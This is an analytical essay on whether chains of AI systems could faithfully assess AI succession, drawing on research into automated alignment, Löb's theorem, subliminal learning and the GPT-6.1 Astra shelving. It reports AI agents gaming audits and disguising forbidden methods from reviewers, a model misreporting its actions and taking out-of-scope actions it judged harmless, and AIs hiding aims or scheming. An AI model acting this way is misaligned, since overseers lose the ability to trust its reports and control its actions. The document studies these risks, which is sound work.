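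Redwood Research proposes that the AIs at the starting point should match top human experts in safety research, judgement and making the situation go well, and keep doing so through the equivalent of decades of work. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that most of the difficulty is in getting AIs to safely match experts for about a month, and that extending that to a decade is easier. If they are right, people could test most of what matters directly, because a month is short enough for humans to do the same work and compare the results.

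Their guess is more plausible for safety research than for moral reflection, because an AI's moral views may start to diverge from a human's only after far more than a month of thought.

Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but say it's unclear how it works or how easily AIs could get into it. They tentatively estimate that, given a good start, the AIs would have an over 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. Getting that good start is the difficult part, and the estimate is about surviving the arrival of powerful AI, not about whether the AIs would reach the right answer on succession.

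They also discuss the work needed to keep each generation trustworthy, beyond the work of making it more capable. The amount of this extra work could decide whether the basin is useful. It might be negligible, or it might be ten times the effort spent on capabilities. If it were ten times, a developer in a race would be tempted to skip some of it, and that alone could push r above 1. Redwood Research recommends that people defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum the job requires. This seems sensible for a reflecting AI too, since a shorter chain gives errors fewer chances to grow.

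### Who could tell whether errors are shrinking?

Early in a chain, people could hardly tell the good case from the bad one. If the error starts at 0.05, after one step it is still 0.05 when r is 0.8 and 0.065 when r is 1.1. On a test of 100 questions with known answers, people would expect five mistakes in the good case and six or seven in the bad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After five steps, the error in the bad case has reached 0.14, which is much easier to notice. But by then the AIs may be working mainly on questions nobody knows the answers to.

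Bowkis and colleagues give the strongest reason to fear that r is above 1. The undetected errors they warn about could build up in a chain where Agent 0 helps show that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on.

This could happen because developers train the agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice but leaves the rest. The measured error would then fall from one generation to the next while the true error rose, and people would measure r as 0.8 when it was really 1.1. If the agents also designed the tests, a flaw in one test would spread to all later work that relied on it.

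*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a related formal result. A system that keeps improving itself by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real objective, can get worse at the real objective even though its goals never change. An AI could lose its faithfulness in this way.

Large amounts of evidence may not help much either, for the same reason that agreement among similar AIs may not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next agent isn't scheming but share an assumption nobody has noticed. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50 per cent probability that the agent is scheming, and each paper alone would halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers show nothing, it falls only to about 5 per cent.

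In many subjects, people eventually discover such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and better theory showed they were wrong. The worry is that an overconfident safety assessment could lead to catastrophe before anyone could correct it. A chain of AIs that ended in a verdict for succession would have the same problem, because the decisive test of that verdict would be to carry it out.

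The AIs might also share a weakness that human reviewers lack. Clymer notes that if the AIs were all copies of one another, a single idea, perhaps a philosophical one, might spread among them and change all their values. This is a serious danger for a reflecting AI, because its whole job is to think about persuasive philosophical ideas. Humans who were still reading the arguments might notice the problem. Clymer therefore wants the AIs to differ enough that they don't all go wrong in the same circumstances.

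None of this shows that r is above 1. Clymer points out that groups of humans with mixed motives have often moved in reasonable directions over time, and a varied group of AIs might do the same. But people can estimate r only where they can check the answers independently, so the evidence is strongest for short chains and familiar questions, and weakest for the long chain that would decide whether AI should succeed humanity.

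### Löb's theorem and the limits of proof

The most demanding way to pass on trust would be to require an AI to prove that a successor would do nothing bad before building it. Löb's theorem poses an obstacle to this.

The theorem applies to logical systems at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that if such a system can prove "Prov(X) → X", meaning that if the system can prove X, then X is true, then it can prove X.

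This matters when X is something false, such as "0 = 1". Suppose a system could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove that if "0 = 1" is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could therefore prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. An inconsistent system can, because it can prove anything. If a system did prove its own reliability, that would therefore show that it is inconsistent.

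Here is how the theorem blocks a cautious AI:

1. AI A will build AI B only if it can prove that B's actions will be good.
2. B acts only after proving that an action is good.
3. A can't list B's actions in advance. If it could, it would hardly need B.
4. So A has to prove a general claim, that whatever B proves to be good really is good.
5. If B reasons with the same system as A, this amounts to A proving that its own system is reliable, which Löb's theorem forbids.

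A could still approve a successor that used a weaker system. But if every generation did this, each could prove less than the one before, so it would be a poor way to build a superhuman philosopher.

There are partial ways round the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions, from earlier work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The same paper finds delegation easier to handle when the second agent may only think and the first keeps the power to act. The second agent is then more like an adviser than a successor, and this arrangement is easier to handle even when the agents are idealised and never lie.

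The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and philosophers use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once the agents can reason about themselves in certain ways. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

The opposite mistake is to trust one's successors without any reason. Imagine an AI that must eventually press a button but can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself. Each day it trusts that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits, and no version ever presses it. A series of AIs could fail in the same way if every generation left the hardest questions about faithfulness to its wiser successor.

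### Trusting one's later beliefs

People normally trust their own future judgement without proof. Someone who plans to spend a week on a difficult maths problem expects to know more on Friday than on Monday, even though she can't prove that she won't make a mistake. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a mathematical version of this attitude. It describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it runs for longer.

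Roughly speaking, the procedure's current estimate of a quantity equals the estimate it predicts it will have later. If it predicted a higher estimate tomorrow, it would raise its estimate today.

A logical inductor also defers to its later self on particular claims. Suppose it now gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that a very distant digit of pi is 7. If it learns that its later self will be at least 99 per cent sure of the claim, it will become about that sure now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that it can consult its later beliefs only with limited precision, so cut-offs like 99 per cent have to be slightly blurred. This gives the procedure a useful kind of self-trust without requiring it to prove that it is reliable.

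The result is encouraging because it shows that a reasoner can coherently trust a wiser version of itself. But the later self in the theorem is the same procedure after more thought, whereas an AI company may build the next model differently. The theorem also concerns beliefs about questions such as the digits of pi, and it doesn't show that the later self will still care about the same things.

People who use a logical inductor don't have to rely on its own output for evidence that it has these properties, because mathematicians have proved them independently. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observed that AI had begun to succeed by moving from logic to statistical learning. It also argued that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates, since both depend on assumed starting probabilities.

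Löb's theorem therefore doesn't show that a trained model can't judge its successor, because trained models can act without proofs. Logical induction doesn't show that they can judge their successors, either. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the Löbian obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, that probabilistic methods partly avoid this problem, and that such limits restrict self-improvement without making it impossible. Finding out how well today's models improve other models requires experiments.

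### AI systems that align other AI systems

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something close to a single step in passing trust from one generation of AI to the next. For each of ten known failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking, five automated researchers running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent read the literature, proposed training methods, spent about half an hour training a small model with each method, and checked how the model scored.

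For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

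The part most relevant to passing on trust is an early study in which a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general capability index. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

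That is impressive for so little data, and it shows that a model can improve a somewhat more capable one when it has a score to optimize. But humans chose the failures and the audit, and Sonnet was optimizing for the same audit that produced the final figure. The early version of Opus had also already received some alignment training. None of the audit's ten measures covers faithfulness after a thousand years of reflection, and a single step gives little indication of what would happen over twenty.

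A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent retested an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it imitated the format of the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. In a ladder, an agent that cheats may also examine the next generation.

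### Two rejected papers

AI agents have done much worse on research without a score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded what the agents wrote.

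Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering and proposed ideas much like the human authors' first ideas. But they dropped the promising ones after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One of the human authors complained that an agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no working signal existed. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

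The ladder depends on judging being easier than doing, and the study offers mild support for this. The agents could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts. The reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. Testing this would require giving it good papers as well.

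Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models, which may well do better. The results still fit the pattern in the Anthropic study, where the agents excelled because someone had already defined success. A reflecting AI would have to decide for itself much of what counts as success.

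### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Even a careful examiner could miss something that one model passes to another during training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a related model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, and might answer a question about its favourite animal with a cat pun.

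Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small model from the Qwen family. Other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. The effect matters for a chain of AIs because developers often train new models on text that older ones produced. A person could read every line of that text, find nothing wrong, and approve it even though it would pass on an unwanted trait.

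The teacher's fondness for cats was harmless and came only from an instruction, so it doesn't show that a complicated hidden aim would spread as easily. The effect may also be narrower than it first appeared. The 2026 paper, as its title indicates, attributes it to LoRA, a method of adjusting a model that needs little computation because it trains only a small set of added numbers. If that is right, developers who train their models in other ways may have less to fear.

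This kind of inheritance could even help, since a faithful teacher might also pass on its faithfulness. But people couldn't tell from the data which trait the student had received. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk in their main experiments by forbidding their agents to train a model on data distilled from the agents themselves or from other leading models. A series of AI generations could adopt the same rule, so that each generation examines the next but doesn't produce its training data.

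## Whether a faithful simulator is evidence that AI would be a good successor

Suppose people verify, without taking the AI's word for it, that an AI simulates human reflection faithfully. They could then ask it whether AI succession should go ahead. Some may feel no need to ask, because an AI that understands human values so well already looks like a good successor.

### Four properties that can come apart

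Ideally, a successor would represent human values, meaning it could work out what humans would want on reflection. Those values would also motivate it and determine what it did, and it would pass them on to the systems that replaced it. Finally, its life would have moral worth. A faithful simulator represents human values by definition, but it needn't have any of the other three properties.

An AI that wanted power could use an accurate model of human reflection to find the arguments most likely to persuade people. Similarly, a con artist may know what a lonely widow cares about better than her children do, and use that knowledge to empty her bank account.

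An AI could understand human values, and even act on them, without passing them on to the AI it builds to replace it, just as a fluent Welsh speaker can raise children who speak only English. It might build the replacement in a hurry, or use a training method that has an effect it didn't foresee.

A faithful AI might also feel nothing. A mouse probably has a life that can go well or badly, though it knows nothing about human values.

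*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on a 2018 post by Paul Christiano, distinguishes an AI whose preferences are desirable from an AI that people can harm or benefit. Most people already make a similar distinction with dogs, which they think deserve kindness but wouldn't put in charge of human affairs. Christiano worried that compassionate people would confuse the two when thinking about AI. They might start by arguing that we should care about an AI's welfare and end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do.

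The properties can also conflict. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating ones that threaten humanity. For example, researchers who want to know whether an AI lies under pressure might have to threaten it thousands of times, which would be cruel if it can suffer.

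Faithfulness could still be good evidence of the other properties without guaranteeing them, just as dark clouds are a good reason to take an umbrella even though it may not rain.

### The dispute over what GPT-4 understood

AI researcher Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started a long debate about a similar inference. It addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long argued that alignment is very hard. By then, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly, and it generally did what users meant even when they put it badly. Barnett thought this should make all three somewhat more optimistic.

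Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values, and always expected it to be hard to make an AI care about them. But he thinks MIRI also saw an intermediate difficulty, which was building something that would tell people how good or bad an outcome was. Understanding human values wouldn't be enough for this, because an AI that understood them might still lie or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4 came close to solving this problem, since it judged outcomes openly and about as well as an average person.

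One of his examples comes from an essay by Yudkowsky in which someone wants their mother out of a dangerous building and asks a genie only to move her further from the centre. The genie throws her out. The essay's lesson is that the wish left out most of what the person cared about, such as their mother's health. GPT-4 could have explained what was wrong with the rescue without anyone having to write down all those concerns for it.

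Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting values into an AI's goals, and that the complexity of those values made this harder because there was more to get right.

Another participant suggested that the complexity might no longer matter, since a designer could give the AI a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Bensinger answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves much of the alignment problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and follow its reasoning as it happened. They are right that this would make the advice much better, but the advice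 would help only if the AI wanted to follow it.

One critic challenged the sceptics too, asking how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might understand morality without caring about it. He finds these possibilities less plausible than the simpler explanation that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of such models do. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that simplicity alone isn't enough to choose between the explanations.

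A participant closer to Yudkowsky's side took the more moderate position that current language models care about our preferences, but not robustly. Robust caring would hold up in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger pressure to achieve results, and it wouldn't have to compete with other aims. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules. This is a helpful way to put the disagreement because researchers can test for robustness.

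The two sides also seem to mean different things by "human values". Barnett mostly means what people say when asked, while MIRI often means what they would want after ideal reflection. GPT-4's sensible answers are evidence only about what people say. A simulator proven to be faithful could report both, so it would be a much stronger example for Barnett than GPT-4 was.

Yudkowsky could accept all this and still refuse to put the simulator in charge. If any sufficiently capable AI, whatever its own goals, can work out what humans would conclude, then a faithful simulation is mostly evidence that the AI is capable.

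### Knowing the rule and breaking it

An AI's conduct can get worse as its abilities improve. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

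According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

A model that can do complex professional work can presumably understand an instruction to ask first. So it probably didn't break the rules just because it misunderstood them, although it may sometimes have misjudged where its limits were.

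The UK's AI Security Institute found more direct evidence when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless. The institute ran these tests in simulation without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra's awareness of the simulation may have affected its behaviour. The tests therefore show that a model can break a rule it has recognised, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

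Changes between versions are also relevant to succession. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the next version did worse. OpenAI had warned in a 9 September clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. People could not restrict a successor this way, because they would not control it.

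### A model in which faithfulness and successor quality are linked

The earlier probability model treated faithfulness (F) and a good successor (S) as independent. Suppose instead that the successor would be good with probability 0.7 if the AI is faithful and 0.2 if it isn't. If people again give F a probability of 0.6, then before they ask anything

P(S) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Learning that the AI is faithful raises S to 0.7 before the AI has said a word about succession. If a faithful AI's verdict is right nine times in ten, as before, a yes then gives

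P(S | F, yes) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95.

The result is very different if people don't know whether the AI is faithful and an unfaithful one says yes with probability 0.9:

P(S | yes) = 0.45 / 0.756 ≈ 0.60.

In the independent model, the same yes raised S to 0.68. The increase is smaller in this model because when an unfaithful AI says yes, the successor is usually bad.

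Much therefore depends on the gap between 0.7 and 0.2. The table varies the gap but keeps S at 0.5 before anyone asks.

| Chance of a good successor if the AI is faithful | Chance if it is unfaithful | After a yes from an AI known to be faithful | After a yes from an AI nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

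As the gap widens, independent evidence of faithfulness becomes more valuable and a yes from an untested AI becomes less valuable. The size of the gap could even determine whether to hand over power. When a bad successor was worth minus 100, a handover needed S to be at least about 0.92. A yes from an AI proven faithful leaves S just below that threshold if there is no gap, but raises it enough if there is a modest one.

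Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about succession. One who shares Barnett's expectation that alignment generalises well might accept the last row. Another, persuaded by Yudkowsky, might put S at 0.05 whether or not the AI is faithful, and a yes from an AI proven faithful would then raise S only to 0.32.

Even for an optimist, 0.95 is probably too high, because it depends on the assumption that reflecting humans could usually recognise a bad successor. Simulated humans can reason only from the evidence they have, so if a candidate has hidden its aims from everyone, an accurate simulation of human judgement will include the mistake of trusting it. Suppose half of the bad successors have hidden their aims in this way, and the simulated humans approve of them as readily as good ones. A yes then raises S from 0.70 only to about 0.81.

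### What would widen or close the gap

Faithfulness is the strongest evidence about a successor when the successor is the same model that passed the tests. The evidence is weaker if the successor would be a new model built by the same method. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the new model resembles the old one in the ways that matter, and that if it doesn't, the chance of a good successor returns to 0.5. The overall chance of a good successor is then 0.6 if the tested AI is faithful and 0.35 if it isn't, as in the second row of the table. The change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that people shouldn't assume a much closer resemblance without checking.

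Power might also change how an AI behaves. An AI that only answers questions has little to gain from ignoring people's interests and may be replaced if they notice, whereas a successor would have far more to gain and nobody could replace it. If power corrupted one in five of the faithful AIs that would otherwise have governed well, 0.7 would fall to 0.56, and a yes would barely be enough for the handover that needed 0.92. Human rulers often get worse in office, but that may be because of appetites that an AI needn't have, so we can't assume that AIs would do the same.

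An AI's good values might also last only until it reflects on them. One argument for expecting this is that long tasks seem to require an ability to reconsider one's approach, which could also lead an AI to reconsider its values. A plumber who can't loosen a pipe tries another wrench, then another joint, and then asks whether the pipe needs to come out at all. An AI that works for months without supervision will also need to reconsider its approach, and it is most efficient to do so when this would change what it does next. If thinking about its values would lead the AI to stop serving humans, that would be such a change, so the same habit might lead it to think about its values.

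The AI could then find that its values conflict. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push somebody in front of it to save the five. People who try to make such intuitions consistent sometimes end up with moral views far from the ones they started with, and the AI might too.

This argument has four steps. Long tasks must require the ability to step back, that ability must spread to every subject, it must extend to the AI's own values, and those values must then change for the worse. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the argument has about a 41 per cent chance. Humans are a partial counterexample, since most of us change our methods every day but rarely reconsider what we are living for.

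A reflecting AI might simulate a thousand years of debate about whether digital minds owe humans anything, and then apply the best arguments to itself. Dale and Saad propose a partial test, suggesting that a system whose values go wrong when it encounters evolutionary debunking arguments is probably vulnerable to other failures. People could show an AI these arguments and see whether its conduct changed, though an AI that had decided to stop serving humans might hide that decision.

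### Christiano's simulated civilisation

Christiano's 2018 post describes a more elaborate way to test a successor. Developers would simulate an Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They would then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Christiano calls the idea "completely insane" and doesn't recommend it, but he uses it to argue that some AIs could be good successors even if nobody had aligned them with human wishes. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI.

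Christiano's argument relies on the golden rule. If every civilisation that faced such a gamble followed the scheme, each would give up its own planet and get another elsewhere, which seems better than a one-in-ten chance of extinction. But a selfish civilisation could keep its own planet and accept a second one. He proposes testing each simulated civilisation and releasing it only if it is "nice", meaning that it would hand control to a simulated civilisation of its own rather than risk extinction. He adds that we have a self-interested reason to be nice, because we can't be sure we aren't inside such a test ourselves.

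Developers might be able to run the test without simulating a whole world, by putting individuals and small groups in revealing situations. Christiano thinks they might predict what modern humanity would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people at once. If only one civilisation in ten passed, developers would need about ten attempts.

The main objection in the comments is that developers couldn't observe the conduct they care about most, which is what the civilisation would do once it was advanced enough to simulate and release others. To observe that, they would have to run the civilisation and all of its simulations on their own computers, so they could release only civilisations with less computing power than themselves. Otherwise they would have to stop early and extrapolate, and the critic thought that predicting alien politics might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

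Christiano replied that developers could show the civilisation fake results. Simulating people who believe they have seen an enormous computation takes much less computing power than performing the computation. Developers could also vary the conditions, watch what different groups did, and ask some of the aliens to explain how their society would decide.

These are good answers to the problem of cost, but they don't fully solve the problem of extrapolation. The commentary on Christiano's post points out that a civilisation whose members suspected a test might behave well only until they were certain that nobody could take their power away, which might be long after the real handover. The test also covers only one decision. A civilisation could be generous to simulated aliens and still farm its own animals in terrible conditions.

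People assessing a faithful simulator would also have to extrapolate, from its answers to its conduct in power.

### Would the simulated humans be better successors?

If a faithful AI works by simulating human deliberators in detail, the simulated humans might be better successors than the AI itself. They would have human values and act on them, and they might well be conscious. The AI that runs them may know accurately what they think without sharing their values or being conscious. A successful test of faithfulness could therefore be better evidence about the simulated humans than about the simulator. Christiano compares releasing his simulated alien civilisation to copying human minds into computers, and simulated humans would be much more like us than his aliens.

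An AI might predict the outcome of a thousand years of debate from general patterns in how opinions change, just as a pollster can predict an election without copying the voters. Such an AI may not contain any simulated people to hand power to.

Even if the simulated people did exist, deliberating well wouldn't show that they could govern. Most of us would trust a careful jury to decide a murder case, but not to run the country forever. Whoever controlled the computers could also edit the new rulers or switch them off, so if the AI still controlled the computers, it would hold the real power.

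Making the deliberators candidates could also bias their verdict. If they knew they might inherit the future, they would be tempted to vote for themselves. Humans reflecting for themselves wouldn't have that temptation, so the simulation would no longer be faithful. Developers could keep the plan secret until after the vote, but they would have to hope that the deliberators stayed the same once they learned the truth. If the deliberators were conscious, people would need to decide what to do with them in any case, because ending the simulation would kill them.

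### Successors that don't share human values

Some people think faithfulness matters less because a successor could be valuable without sharing human values. Totalists, who judge a population by its total welfare, have no direct reason to favour human preferences over an AI's. A civilisation of conscious minds that loved making paperclips might contain a great deal of happiness, even though paperclips are worthless in themselves. The desire to make them isn't obviously less noble than many people's desire to own a luxury watch.

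Defenders of this view also think that an unaligned AI is likely to be conscious and not especially strange. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. So consciousness may have evolved more than once, and might arise in AIs too. AIs trained on human writing will probably absorb many human ideas about what matters, even if their preferences don't match ours exactly.

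Even an AI that did what humans wanted might not create much welfare. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and humans breed most farm animals to eat them.

In the linked model, this view raises the chance that a successor would be good even if the AI is unfaithful. If that chance were 0.6 instead of 0.2, S would start at 0.66, and learning that the AI was faithful would raise it only to 0.70. Such a small change would hardly justify spending decades on tests of faithfulness.

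When Christiano wrote the post, his best guess was that a good unaligned successor could recover 25 per cent of the value otherwise lost by failing to align AI, though he said further thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. But he rejects the assumption that AIs would resemble our children. They might equally resemble corporations, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit in its own strange way. Companies might also design AIs to seem sympathetic, so people could easily feel more sympathy for an automated PepsiCo than for an AI that deserved it.

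In the comments he adds that what an AI wants will probably matter much more than what it feels. If happy minds are only a by-product of what an AI wants, it has no reason to create many of them. The minds it did create might also suffer. It could build vast numbers of robot workers that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to control their behaviour, and if it didn't care about suffering, it would have no reason to look for a kinder method.

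One reader doubted that a valuable successor could be entirely unaligned. A strange and wonderful AI civilisation might delight us, but few of us would want a boring one or one devoted to hatred, so any civilisation we approved of would have to share some of our values at some level. This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Even so, someone who isn't already a totalist would want to know whether humans would welcome the happy paperclip-makers after thinking about it long enough, and they could find out from a faithful AI.
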